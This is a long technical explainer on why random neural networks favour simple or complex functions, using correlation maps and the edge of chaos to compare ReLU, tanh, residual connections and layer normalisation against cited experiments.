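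The example refutes the claim that neural networks inherently favour simple functions. It also shows that gradient descent doesn't supply the missing bias by itself. But it is a contrived existence proof, because fixing the input weights removes much of what an ordinary network can adjust. A tanh network with large weights is a less artificial example. Designers can also change the bias on purpose. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a search for activation functions whose bias suits a given task better than ReLU's.

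Teney and colleagues go further and describe each architecture as biased towards its own level of complexity, which may be high. But the score measures only the complexity of what a typical draw of the weights produces. The seven-input tanh networks with large weights computed mostly complex tables, yet they were still more likely to compute any given simple table than any given complex one. A random function also scores high, and it has no bias. A high score is therefore better read as a sign of weak simplicity bias, unless it exceeds the score of white noise.

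### Does the shape of the weight distribution matter?

All of these experiments used uniformly distributed weights. Teney and colleagues write that normal, long-tailed and "uniform-ball" distributions led to similar findings, but the appendix they cite as evidence is about trained networks and has no such results.

In a related test, Teney and colleagues trained networks on the photograph, then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. Training had given the weights a long-tailed distribution, so a shuffled network is in effect a random network with long-tailed weights. The shuffled ReLU networks fell back to low complexity. The shuffled tanh, Gaussian and sine networks remained more complex than they had been before training, which is consistent with their sensitivity to large weights.

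In theory, too, the shape of the weight distribution should matter little. A neuron in a wide layer sums many independent terms. If each term has finite variance, the sum is close to normal whatever the terms' distribution, so only the variance matters.

### Deeper networks and more inputs

Teney and colleagues relied on simulation alone, a limitation they acknowledge, and their networks were small, with two inputs and six layers. *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) supplies some of the missing theory. It studies infinitely wide random networks whose inputs lie on a sphere and whose weights are normally distributed, scaled so that the signal has the same variance at every layer. On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of waves, and their degree corresponds to frequency.

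They also simulated networks with 500 neurons per layer on an ordinary sphere. The table gives the highest degree needed to account for 99% of the output variance.

| Depth | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 40 | 3 | 135 |
| 60 | 2 | 547 |
| 80 | 1 | more than 1537 |

This agrees with Neural Redshift for ReLU and tanh, even at depths far beyond six layers and with a different weight distribution. The two studies seem to disagree about Gaussian activations. In the theory, a Gaussian network without biases approaches a constant function as it gets deeper, and in simulation its output hardly varied over the sphere by depth 20. Neural Redshift, however, found that depth made Gaussian networks much more complex.

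The weight scale accounts for this. According to the theory, multiplying the input of the Gaussian by more than about 1.55 reverses the effect of depth, and most of the scales in Neural Redshift were far larger. So depth amplifies whatever tendency the activation and the weight scale already have, rather than raising complexity in general, as the summary table in Neural Redshift suggests. The effect of depth is less clear for GELU. The theory predicts that GELU networks flatten with depth, whereas Teney and colleagues saw a slight rise in complexity, in shallower networks that also had biases.

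The grid is impractical for more than a few inputs. With 64 values per input, ten inputs would need more than 10¹⁸ points. For images of handwritten digits, Teney and colleagues instead evaluated random networks along straight lines between corners of the input space and compressed the results to measure their complexity. Complexity again rose with scale for tanh, Gaussian and sine activations.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, developed the same idea with Chebyshev polynomials. They fitted a polynomial to the network's output along the line between two real data points, then averaged the orders, weighting each by the size of its coefficient. They proved that measuring along such lines is enough to rank polynomials by degree, because a polynomial restricted to a random line almost never loses degree. Using lines between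 images of random noise instead gave a measure that tracked generalisation slightly less well. They applied the measure to trained networks, so whether the component table holds for random networks on realistic inputs remains largely untested.

### Differences in shape that the score misses

Teney and colleagues point out that the images from random ReLU and tanh networks look different in ways that average frequency doesn't measure. Later theoretical work describes some of these differences precisely.

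The activation function affects how smooth a random network is, meaning how many times the function it computes can be differentiated. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) proved in *Beyond ReLU* that for infinitely wide random networks with a continuous activation, smoothness depends on how smooth the activation is at zero and, in the usual cases, not on depth. ReLU and SELU both have a corner at zero, so they produce functions of the same limited smoothness. GELU, Swish and tanh have no kink, so they produce infinitely smooth functions.

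A network's smoothness at fine scales doesn't follow the ranking by complexity. A deep tanh network with large weights oscillates rapidly, but each oscillation is a smooth curve when viewed closely enough. A ReLU network changes slowly overall but stays rough at the finest scales. GELU and ReLU have nearly the same Fourier score, yet GELU networks are smooth at these scales and ReLU networks are not.

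The activation function also affects the boundary between regions where the output is above and below some value. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the boundary's expected size for any number of input dimensions. It grows exponentially with depth for tanh but is the same at every depth for ReLU. On an ordinary sphere, the line where a ReLU network's output changes sign has the same expected length as the equator, which is also the length for a linear function without a bias. An activation that jumps from 0 to 1 produces a boundary so jagged that it is a fractal. Its dimension is 1.5 after one hidden layer and 1.75 after two, and it approaches 2, the dimension of the sphere's surface, as more layers are added.

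## Why do ReLU networks stay simple as they get deeper?

Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth they tried, while tanh networks with large weights became more complex with more layers. Calculating how similar two inputs are after each layer explains both results. Each layer turns the two inputs into two lists of numbers, which are either more or less alike than the ones it received. For very wide networks, a single formula gives this change in similarity, and applying it once per layer predicts how the whole function behaves at any depth.

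### The infinite-width limit

As the layers of a random network get wider, the weighted totals that a neuron computes for different inputs approach a joint normal distribution. In the idealised limit of infinite width, the match is exact, and the total is a random function of the input called a Gaussian process. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, credit the idea to Radford Neal, who proposed it in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, and separately Alexander Matthews and colleagues, extended it to deep networks.

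The limit is useful because a joint normal distribution with mean zero depends only on the variance at each input and the covariance between each pair. Suppose the weight scale keeps the variance at 1 in every layer. The joint distribution for two inputs then depends only on the correlation between their totals, called their similarity u. It equals 1 if every neuron gives both inputs the same total and 0 if the totals are unrelated. For raw inputs of equal length, u is the cosine of the angle between them. Two long random strings of zeros and ones have a similarity of about 0.5.

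The similarity one layer up depends on the average of φ(h)φ(h′) over the neurons in the layer, where h and h′ are a neuron's totals for the two inputs. In a wide layer this average is close to its expected value, which gives the correlation map:

k(u) = E[φ(Z₁)φ(Z₂)] / E[φ(Z)²]

Here Z, Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal variables, Z₁ and Z₂ have correlation u, and E denotes an average. A network with L hidden layers applies k to the starting similarity L times. Width does not appear in the formula, which fits Teney and colleagues' finding that extra neurons made no difference.

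### The correlation map of a ReLU layer

For the ReLU, k has an exact formula. Z₁ and Z₂ behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = u. The product of the two ReLU outputs is zero unless both projections are positive, which happens when the point lies within a wedge of angle π − θ. Averaging the product over that wedge, and dividing by E[φ(Z)²] = 1/2, gives

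k(u) = [√(1 − u²) + u(π − arccos u)] / π

At u = 0.5, the square root is 0.866 and π − arccos u is 2.094, so k = (0.866 + 0.5 × 2.094)/3.142 = 0.609. Applying k again gives 0.684. The table continues the sequence and compares it with two other activations.

| Hidden layers | ReLU | Gaussian, e^(−x²/2) | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
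| 5 | 0.81 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

As a ReLU network gets deeper, its representations of different inputs become more alike, while in a tanh network they become less alike. The network's outputs for different inputs are correlated in the same way as these representations, so a deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input.

The ReLU brings two inputs closer together through the neurons whose totals for them have opposite signs. If both totals are positive, the ReLU leaves their difference unchanged. If both are negative, it sets both to zero, which removes their difference but also their signal. If one is positive and the other negative, it replaces the negative one with zero, which moves the two closer. The share of such neurons is θ/π, which is a third at u = 0.5 but only about a tenth at u = 0.96, so convergence slows as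 the inputs become more alike. Hayou and colleagues proved that 1 − u eventually shrinks like 9π²/(2L²) with depth L, so doubling the depth of an already deep network cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter.

### The slope that separates order from chaos

Two identical inputs stay identical, so k(1) = 1 for every activation. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of k at u = 1. If a neuron's two totals differ by a small amount δ, its outputs differ by about φ′(Z)δ, where φ′ is the derivative of the activation. Squaring, averaging and dividing by the average squared output gives

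1 − k(u) ≈ (1 − u) × E[φ′(Z)²] / E[φ(Z)²]

The ratio on the right is the slope, k′(1). If the slope is below 1, each layer shrinks a small gap between inputs by a constant factor, and if it is above 1, each layer widens the gap.

| Activation | E[φ′(Z)²] | E[φ(Z)²] | Slope at 1 | Similarity that two different inputs approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.192 | 0.577 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
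| GELU | 0.456 | 0.425 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| Tanh | 0.464 | 0.394 | 1.18 | 0 |

The ReLU's slope is exactly 1 because it keeps half of the values unchanged and sets the other half to zero, which halves both the squared signal and the squared difference between signals. Tanh flattens large values, which shrinks the signal more than it shrinks small differences between signals.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues introduced this analysis in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They called a network ordered if nearby inputs converge and chaotic if they separate. They tested the theory on random tanh networks with 1000 neurons per layer, and its predictions matched the simulations well. They also passed a circle of inputs through three networks that differed only in weight scale. With large weights, the circle was a tangle by the tenth layer. In the chaotic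 regime, the curvature of such a curve grows exponentially with depth but not with width.

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used the slope to calculate how quickly the gap between two inputs shrinks with depth. In the ordered regime, it shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln k′(1) layers, which is about 9.5 layers for a slope of 0.9 and about 100 for a slope of 0.99. At a slope of exactly 1, a boundary called the edge of chaos, this number is infinite and the gap shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

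### Three classes of deep network

Di Lillo and colleagues found in simulations on the sphere that ReLU networks stayed at low frequencies while tanh networks did not, and they derived this contrast from the slope. Their theorem treats the shares of the output variance at degree 0 (a constant), degree 1, degree 2 and so on as a probability distribution, and describes how that distribution changes with depth.

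| Class | Slope | Function at great depth | Steepness at great depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-disorder | below 1 | approaches a constant exponentially fast | vanishes |
| Sparse | exactly 1 | approaches a constant slowly | stays the same |
| High-disorder | above 1 | does not approach a constant | grows exponentially |

The last column follows from the chain rule. L applications of k give a function whose slope at 1 is k′(1)^L, which is also the variance of the output's rate of change in any direction along the sphere. This variance is 1 for ReLU at every depth and about 480,000 for tanh at 80 layers.

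The simulations follow the same pattern. Di Lillo and colleagues averaged the lowest and highest outputs on the sphere over 1000 random draws. For ReLU, these averages were −1.46 and 1.53 with one hidden layer, and narrowed to −0.38 and 0.26 with 80. For the Gaussian activation, they were less than 0.0001 apart at 20 layers. For tanh, the range widened from ±1.73 to ±4.88. A tanh network's output has variance 1 at each point at every depth, so extremes this large arise because the deep function has very many nearly unrelated patches.

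Their paper lists GELU as low-disorder, which seems to be wrong. The slope formula gives 1.07, which makes GELU high-disorder and is consistent with the slight rise in complexity that Teney and colleagues measured. The rise is small because the slope is close to 1 and because the similarity between two different inputs approaches 0.76 rather than 0, so a large part of the output remains a constant shared by all inputs.

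### What remains in a deep ReLU function

A deep ReLU function is nearly constant, yet it is as steep on average as a shallow one. With L layers, the output typically differs from its average over the sphere by about 7/L. Since the average steepness doesn't change with depth, this variation must occur over shorter and shorter distances as the network gets deeper.

Di Lillo and colleagues simulated ReLU networks and found that as depth increased from 20 to 80 layers, the highest degree needed to cover 99% of the variance fell, but the degree needed to cover 99.99% rose from 36 to 59. In the infinite-width limit, the steepness has the same distribution at every point, so the remaining variance takes the form of low, narrow bumps across the whole sphere. They interpret it as isolated spikes that take up a negligible part of the sphere, but "isolated" describes the frequencies better than the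 positions.

The results of Holzmüller and Schölpple imply that, regardless of depth, the variance of a ReLU network at degree ℓ falls like 1/ℓ⁴ at very high frequencies. Depth only changes how much variance the network has at low degrees, before that decline begins.

The slope also determines how the boundary where the output crosses a given level grows or shrinks with depth. In their work on fractal geometry, Di Lillo and colleagues proved that the boundary's expected size is proportional to k′(1) raised to the power L/2. On an ordinary sphere, the line where a tanh network changes sign is expected to be about 700 times as long as the equator at 80 layers, while for a Gaussian activation the expected length at 20 layers is about 1/59,000 of the equator. For a ReLU network the expected length is one equator at every depth, but most deep ReLU networks have no sign boundary at all. Their average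 output is too far from zero for the small bumps to change its sign, so they give every input the same label. The few whose average output is close to zero have very long boundaries.

For an activation that jumps from 0 to 1, the slope at u = 1 is infinite. Each layer turns a small gap t = 1 − u into about √(2t)/π, so a gap of 0.0001 becomes 0.0045, 0.030 and 0.078 after one, two and three layers. Smaller gaps grow by a larger factor, which produces the fractal boundaries described earlier. Each layer halves the exponent of t, which is why the boundary's dimension on an ordinary sphere is 2 − 1/2ᴸ.

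Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, calculated the expected number of critical points (peaks, valleys and saddle points) on a sphere of dimension d. As the depth L increases, this number levels off if the slope k′(1) is below 1, grows like L^(d/2) if the slope equals 1, and grows like k′(1)^(Ld/2) if it is above 1. In the low-disorder class, the number levels off above zero even though the function becomes constant, because a peak counts however low it is. The theorem requires a smoother function than a ReLU network produces. In simulations of ReLU networks, the count kept rising as the map of the sphere became finer, which suggests that there are infinitely many critical points.

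Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026), in *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, study how much random networks differ from one another. They subtract each network's average output, rescale what is left, and measure quantities such as the area of the input sphere where it exceeds a threshold. If distant parts of the sphere varied independently, this area would be normally distributed across networks. For deep ReLU networks and a nonzero threshold, it is normal only on spheres of dimension one or two. In higher dimensions, which include nearly all practical inputs, distant regions stay correlated and the distribution is not normal.

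### Why weight scale does not matter for a plain ReLU network

The correlation map explains the effect of depth, but ReLU networks are insensitive to the weight scale for a simpler reason. ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that ReLU(cx) = c × ReLU(x) for any positive number c. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by c therefore multiplies the output by c once for each layer of weights. This doesn't change the sign of the output at any input or the shape of the function, so Lempel-Ziv complexity and the Fourier score stay the same for any draw of the weights and at any width.

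This no longer holds when the network has biases, because they do not grow with the weights. Multiplying all the weights by c gives the same function, up to a constant factor, as keeping the weights and dividing the biases in the first layer by c, in the second by c², in the third by c³, and so on. With c = 10, the biases in the third layer become a thousand times smaller relative to the signal, and the network behaves almost like one without biases. With c = 1/2, the biases in the sixth layer become 64 times larger relative to the signal, and the output depends mostly on them rather than on the input. The function is simple in both cases, which fits the low complexity that Teney and colleagues measured across their whole range of weight scales in networks with biases.

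Let σ² be the variance of a weight multiplied by the number of neurons in the layer below. Hayou and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with random biases is ordered when its weights are small enough that σ² is below 2. The slope is then σ²/2, so with σ² = 1 the gap between two inputs roughly halves at each layer and is about a millionth of its original size after 20 layers. When they plotted random networks of this kind with 20 layers of 300 neurons, the outputs were almost constant. The output of a 20-layer network with σ² = 2 and no biases varied much more. This is Kaiming He's initialisation, and Hayou and colleagues note that it is the only setting that puts a ReLU network on the edge of chaos with a stable signal.

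### Why tanh can be either simple or chaotic

Experiments and theory appear to conflict on tanh. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, tanh networks with small weights were about as simple as ReLU networks, and in the seven-input experiments at weight scale 1, the two had almost the same prior over functions. But in the theory of Di Lillo and colleagues, tanh is high-disorder.

Unlike ReLU, tanh isn't homogeneous, so its correlation map changes with the size of the signal, which depends on the weight scale σ. Poole and colleagues showed that a tanh network without biases becomes chaotic when σ exceeds 1, because the signal then settles at a positive size, where tanh is nonlinear. Below σ = 1, the signal shrinks with each layer until tanh acts on it almost linearly. The network then computes a nearly linear function with a tiny output, which counts as very simple under any score that ignores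 output size.

Di Lillo and colleagues keep the variance at 1 in every layer. For a tanh network, this requires σ² = 1/0.394, or σ ≈ 1.59, which is well inside the chaotic regime. Their classification therefore describes tanh networks at that weight scale, not all tanh networks. For ReLU networks without biases, the scale makes no difference.

The same boundary between order and chaos applies to the earlier experiments. Glorot and Bengio's range gives σ = 1 between layers of equal width, which is exactly the boundary for tanh without biases. Mingard and colleagues' weight scales of 1 to 8 are values of σ, so σ = 1 lies near the boundary and the larger scales are chaotic unless the biases are large. Teney and colleagues' multiplier α also equals σ between layers of equal width. A random bias adds the same amount to a neuron's total for every input, which makes inputs more alike and raises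 the boundary. Teney and colleagues drew biases uniformly between −1 and 1, for which the formulas give a boundary of about σ = 1.6. Their tanh networks were therefore ordered at the usual starting scale and deep in the chaotic regime at α = 50.

The regimes also take several layers to appear. In Poole and colleagues' tanh networks, the size of the signal settled within about four layers, but the similarity between inputs took about 20. A network with only a few layers may therefore be chaotic by the formula and still compute a fairly simple function.

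### What changes at finite width

Real layers have a finite number of neurons, so the average over a layer differs from its expected value. In a ReLU network with n neurons per layer and He initialisation, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about 5L/n, which is 0.1 for 20 layers of 1000 neurons. The infinite-width theory is therefore accurate when the depth is small compared with the width.

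For the ten layers of 40 neurons in the seven-input experiments, it is 1.25, so the infinite-width formulas are only a rough guide there. Some of this randomness is harmless because it only rescales the function by the same factor for all inputs. The rest differs between inputs and makes the output non-normal, with occasional values far larger than a normal distribution would give. Di Lillo and colleagues leave open what happens when depth and width grow together, but expect it to depend on the ratio of the two.

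Finite networks may also be rougher than their infinite-width limit at the smallest scales. A finite ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases. As the width grows, the creases multiply and each becomes fainter. Holzmüller and Schölpple compare this to a random walk that approaches a continuous path as its steps shrink. They conjecture that the infinite-width limit is half a degree smoother than any finite network, on a scale where each degree is one more derivative.

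Homogeneity does not depend on width, so the function computed by a ReLU network without biases keeps the same shape at every weight scale, even with only three neurons per layer. The Gaussian process describes untrained networks better than trained ones. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that in the Gaussian process limit, the network's internal representations do not depend on the training labels. Several lines of work correct for this, either by adding small non-normal terms to the Gaussian process or by solving for how the similarities between inputs change as the network fits the data.

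## What do residual connections and layer normalisation change?

The correlation maps so far describe plain networks, in which each layer's output replaces its input. Most large networks in use, including transformers, add each layer's output to its input and normalise the signal. In the random networks that Teney and colleagues measured, residual connections lowered complexity, and layer normalisation made complexity independent of weight scale. The correlation map explains both results, but "residual connection" refers to two different designs, which respond differently to weight scale.

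### A skip around the activation function

In Teney and colleagues' networks, the skip bypasses only the activation. Such a network is a plain one with a new activation, ψ(x) = x + φ(x), so the formula for the slope at u = 1 applies directly:

k′(1) = (1 + 2m + E[φ′(Z)²]) / (1 + 2m + E[φ(Z)²]), where m = E[φ′(Z)]

Integration by parts gives E[Zφ(Z)] = E[φ′(Z)] for a standard normal Z, so the term 2m appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For tanh, m is 0.606, so the slope is (2.212 + 0.464)/(2.212 + 0.394) = 1.03, compared with 1.18 without the skip connection. The numerator still exceeds the denominator by 0.07, but the denominator is more than six times as large, so the slope is closer to 1.

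| Activation φ | Slope for φ(x) | Slope for x + φ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Tanh | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Sine | 1.31 | 1.05 |

The skip pulls every slope towards 1, from above or below. The variance of a random tanh network's rate of change grows by a factor of about 480,000 over 80 layers, but with this skip it grows only about eightfold. The effect is larger when the weights are large. If the signal entering tanh has a standard deviation of 10, the slope is about 5.8 without the skip and 1.04 with it, because the skip makes the layer almost linear. This explains why residual connections lowered complexity at every weight scale that Teney and colleagues tried. The slope for tanh is still above 1 with the skip, so a deep enough network of this kind is chaotic.

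### A skip around the whole layer

In standard residual networks and transformers, the skip also bypasses the weights:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + β W φ(hₗ)

The part that the skip goes around, Wφ(h), is called the branch, and β is a fixed number that sets its weight. Suppose the scale of W gives the branch the same variance as h, as He initialisation does for ReLU. The weights in W have mean zero and are independent of h, so the products of h with the branch average out to zero. The variance therefore grows by a factor of 1 + β². The covariance between two inputs with similarity u goes from u to u + β²k(u), in units of the old variance. Dividing one by the other gives the residual correlation map:

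k_res(u) = (u + β²k(u)) / (1 + β²)

Each block changes the similarity by only a fraction β²/(1 + β²) of the amount a plain layer would. With β = 1, a ReLU block moves the similarity from u = 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.609)/2 = 0.55, whereas a plain layer moves it to 0.61. The table shows how the similarity between two inputs changes from a starting value of 0.5.

| Layers or blocks, L | Plain ReLU | Residual, β = 1 | Residual, β² = 1/L |
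|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

With β = 1, a residual ReLU network behaves much like a plain network of half its depth. It still approaches a constant function.

With β = 1/√L, the total change in u stays bounded at any depth. Each block moves u by (k(u) − u)/(L + 1), and k(u) − u shrinks as u grows, so L blocks together move u by less than one plain layer. If β shrinks faster than 1/√L, for example as 1/L, the total change goes to zero and a very deep random network computes a nearly linear function. So β = 1/√L is the borderline at which depth neither flattens the random function nor makes it linear.

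At infinite width, the two designs give the same distribution of functions in one case, when both use ReLU and the standard network has branch weight β = 1/2. Teney and colleagues' residual ReLU networks apply x + ReLU(x), which leaves negative inputs unchanged and doubles positive ones. Up to a constant factor, this is a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) proved in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* that a plain leaky ReLU network has the same correlation map as a residual ReLU network with a suitable branch weight, here β = 1/2.

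### A residual network as a sum over paths

At each block, the signal can go through the branch or around it, so a network of L blocks contains 2ᴸ paths from input to output. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, groups the paths by the number of branches that they pass through, and argues that the paths in each group add up like a random walk because the random branches are nearly independent. In a wide ReLU network, the paths through exactly j branches then carry this share of the output's variance:

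(number of ways to choose j blocks out of L) × β²ʲ / (1 + β²)ᴸ

The share of variance carried by paths through k residual branches equals the probability of k heads in L tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability β²/(1 + β²). With L = 20 blocks and β = 1, paths through 8 to 12 branches carry 74% of the variance, so the network behaves mostly like one about half as deep. With β² = 1/20, paths through at most two branches carry 93%.

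Everett describes this as a trade-off. Short paths protect the signal, but a network made mostly of short paths resembles an ensemble of shallow networks, in which the layers build little on one another. Many frontier language models keep β = 1, and Everett suggests that the stronger branches may help on downstream tasks. These models also normalise the input to each branch, so the signal grows with depth while each branch's output stays the same size. Later blocks therefore change the signal proportionally less, even without a small β.

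Scaled branches also make the infinite-width formulas more reliable. In plain ReLU networks, the random differences between finite networks grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures* (Littwin, Galanti and Wolf, 2020) showed that with β² = 1/L these differences, measured in the neural tangent kernel, stay bounded at a fixed width, however deep the network. This kernel describes how much a training step on one input changes a wide network's output at another.

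### How depth acts when the branch weight is constant

A plain tanh network at unit variance halves a small similarity between two inputs about every ten layers. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, proved that adding residual connections turns this exponential decay into a polynomial one. Tanh outputs are bounded, so each block adds about the same amount of variance, and the total grows in proportion to depth. Block l therefore contributes only about 1/l of the total. In deep layers the signal is so large that tanh acts almost like a switch between −1 and 1, whose correlation map is (2/π) arcsin u, where u is the similarity. When u is small, block l multiplies it by roughly 1 − (1 − 2/π)/l, so the similarity falls like l^(−0.36) and halves each time the depth grows nearly sevenfold.

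Yang and Schoenholz describe residual networks as staying near the edge of chaos. Their theory closely matched simulations of networks with 200 layers of 1000 neurons. When random constants are added at each layer, the similarity between two inputs' representations approaches a value between 0 and 1 instead of 0, also at a polynomial rate.

Skip connections make less difference in ReLU networks. The gap 1 − u still shrinks like 1/L², as in a plain ReLU network without biases, but with a larger constant. The variance also grows by a multiplicative factor at every block, and in Yang and Schoenholz's simulations, values in the ReLU networks exceeded the computer's number range after about 100 layers.

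Results on the neural tangent kernel also show that the skip alone does not prevent degeneracy. In *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021) found that with a constant β the kernel becomes spiky as depth grows. A training step on one input then hardly affects any other input, so the network learns little that carries over to new inputs. With β between 1/√L and 1/L, the kernel keeps a stable shape. Spiky kernels classified less accurately on several real datasets, including CIFAR-10. The paper also proves that the kernel's weight on high frequencies falls off at the same rate with and without skips, so the skip does not change how strongly a very wide ReLU network is biased against fine detail.

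### With a skip, weight scale matters even for ReLU

Multiplying all the weights of a plain ReLU network without biases by a positive constant only rescales its output. This is still true if the network has skip connections that bypass only the activation, because x + ReLU(x) also doubles when x doubles.

It fails when the skip goes around the whole layer. Multiplying W by c multiplies the branch by c but leaves the identity path unchanged, which is equivalent to multiplying β by c. Transformer branches contain two weight matrices, so doubling the weights in both quadruples β. If a block with β = 1 moves the similarity from 0.5 to 0.55, doubling the weights makes it move the similarity to 0.60, almost as far as a plain layer does. Halving them instead moves the similarity only to 0.506, and the block is nearly linear.

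In Everett's notation, α is the weight scale and M is the number of matrices in the branch. ReLU networks with the same βαᴹ compute the same function at initialisation. Everett measured how the gradient behaves at different depths and scales and found that it depended only on βαᴹ√L. The correlation map gives the same combination, since for small β the total change in similarity over L blocks depends on β²L.

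Depending on the weight scale, a deep residual ReLU network can range from a nearly linear function to a nearly constant one. Both are simple by the Fourier score, so a complexity measurement can fail to distinguish them. With tanh branches, the range of functions is wider because large weights also make the branch itself chaotic.

### How layer normalisation works

In a layer without biases, any change in the weight scale cancels out when layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of h. If the layer is also wide, the mean of h is close to zero, and normalisation sets the variance to 1. The slopes for φ(x) in the table above are calculated for this variance, so they apply to normalised plain networks at every weight scale. A normalised tanh network has a slope of about 1.18 even if its weights are so small that it would otherwise be almost linear. Normalisation makes tanh networks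 more complex when their weights are small and less complex when they are large.

The learned scale that usually follows normalisation starts at 1. For tanh, a scale of 10 raises the slope to about 5.8, and a scale of 0.1 brings it to almost exactly 1. With ReLU, the scale only multiplies the layer's output by a constant. Teney and colleagues therefore interpret the learned scale as a way for training to shift a network's preferred complexity without changing its other weights.

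Teney and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, with random weights. They gave the model one random token (a word or piece of a word), had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token, and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the sequence, averaged over 1000 draws. The default model produced fairly simple sequences, and larger scales in the layer normalisation made them more complex. Replacing the GELU activation function with ReLU lowered the complexity, while tanh or sine raised it. The experiment shows that the scale can control complexity in a transformer, but the scale was set by hand, so it does not show that training adjusts complexity this way.

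A residual network with normalisation still depends on its weights. Everett's networks normalised the input to each branch, but the weights after the normalisation still set the size of the branch's output relative to the skip connection.

### Easier training or a useful bias?

Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they bias networks towards simple functions, which suit real data. The more common explanation is that they make networks easier to train.

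Residual connections may make training easier by keeping the gradients at similar inputs related. In a deep plain network, the gradients at two fairly similar inputs become almost unrelated, a problem that David Balduzzi and colleagues named "shattered gradients" in 2017. A training step that helps on one input is then as likely to hurt as to help on the other. In a wide ReLU network, each plain layer multiplies the similarity of the two gradients by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs' representations at that layer. A residual block multiplies it by (1 + β²(1 − θ/π))/(1 + β²), which is closer to 1. The table gives the gradient similarity after 20 layers for inputs with a starting similarity of 0.5.

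| | Plain ReLU | Residual, β = 1 | Residual, β² = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Slowdown in separating the inputs | 44 | 17 | 4 |

The last row applies when gradient descent trains only the final layer. For a final similarity u, it shows the ratio (1 + u)/(1 − u), which is how many times more slowly the network learns to give the two inputs different outputs than to give them the same output. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*: skips with a constant β speed up this kind of training for convolutional networks with many training examples.

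Everett gives another reason. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a product of one matrix per layer, and each multiplication tends to squeeze it into fewer directions. The identity path in a residual connection preserves all directions. In Everett's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks whose gradients spanned only 1–2% of the available directions at initialisation had near-chance accuracy after training.

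These measurements cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the correlation map determines both. The factor 1 − θ/π is the slope of k at u, so the similarity of the gradients is the slope of the whole network's map. A random function whose gradient changes abruptly between nearby inputs is rough. Any change to the map therefore alters both the bias over functions and the ease of training.

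Changing only the optimiser separates them, since the untrained network and its prior over functions stay the same. Zhang, Botev and Martens trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or K-FAC, an optimiser that also estimates how the error surface curves. The standard residual networks used batch normalisation, which normalises each neuron over a group of examples. The plain networks had neither skip connections nor normalisation. The table gives accuracy on held-out images after 90 passes through the data.

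| Network | 50 layers, SGD | 50 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual | 76.3% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Plain, ReLU | 63.7% | 72.6% | 41.6% | 71.8% |
| Plain, tailored leaky ReLU | 71.0% | 74.6% | 70.0% | 74.2% |

At 101 layers, switching from SGD to K-FAC closed 30 points of the 36-point accuracy gap between plain ReLU and residual networks, so most of the benefit of skip connections here came from easier training. The remaining six points could come from a better bias or from training difficulties that K-FAC does not remove. The tailored activation narrows the gap further, but it also changes the correlation map, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations. Adding layer normalisation to the plain ReLU networks made almost no difference with K-FAC and lowered accuracy with SGD. The correlation map predicts no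 benefit, since normalising a wide ReLU layer only rescales its signal.

Transformers depend more heavily on skip connections. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard transformer does not train at all without them. In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues traced this failure in image transformers to attention, since the other parts still worked reasonably well without skips. A transformer with a modified form of attention does train without skips or normalisation, but according to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), it needs about five times as many steps to perform as well as a standard one.

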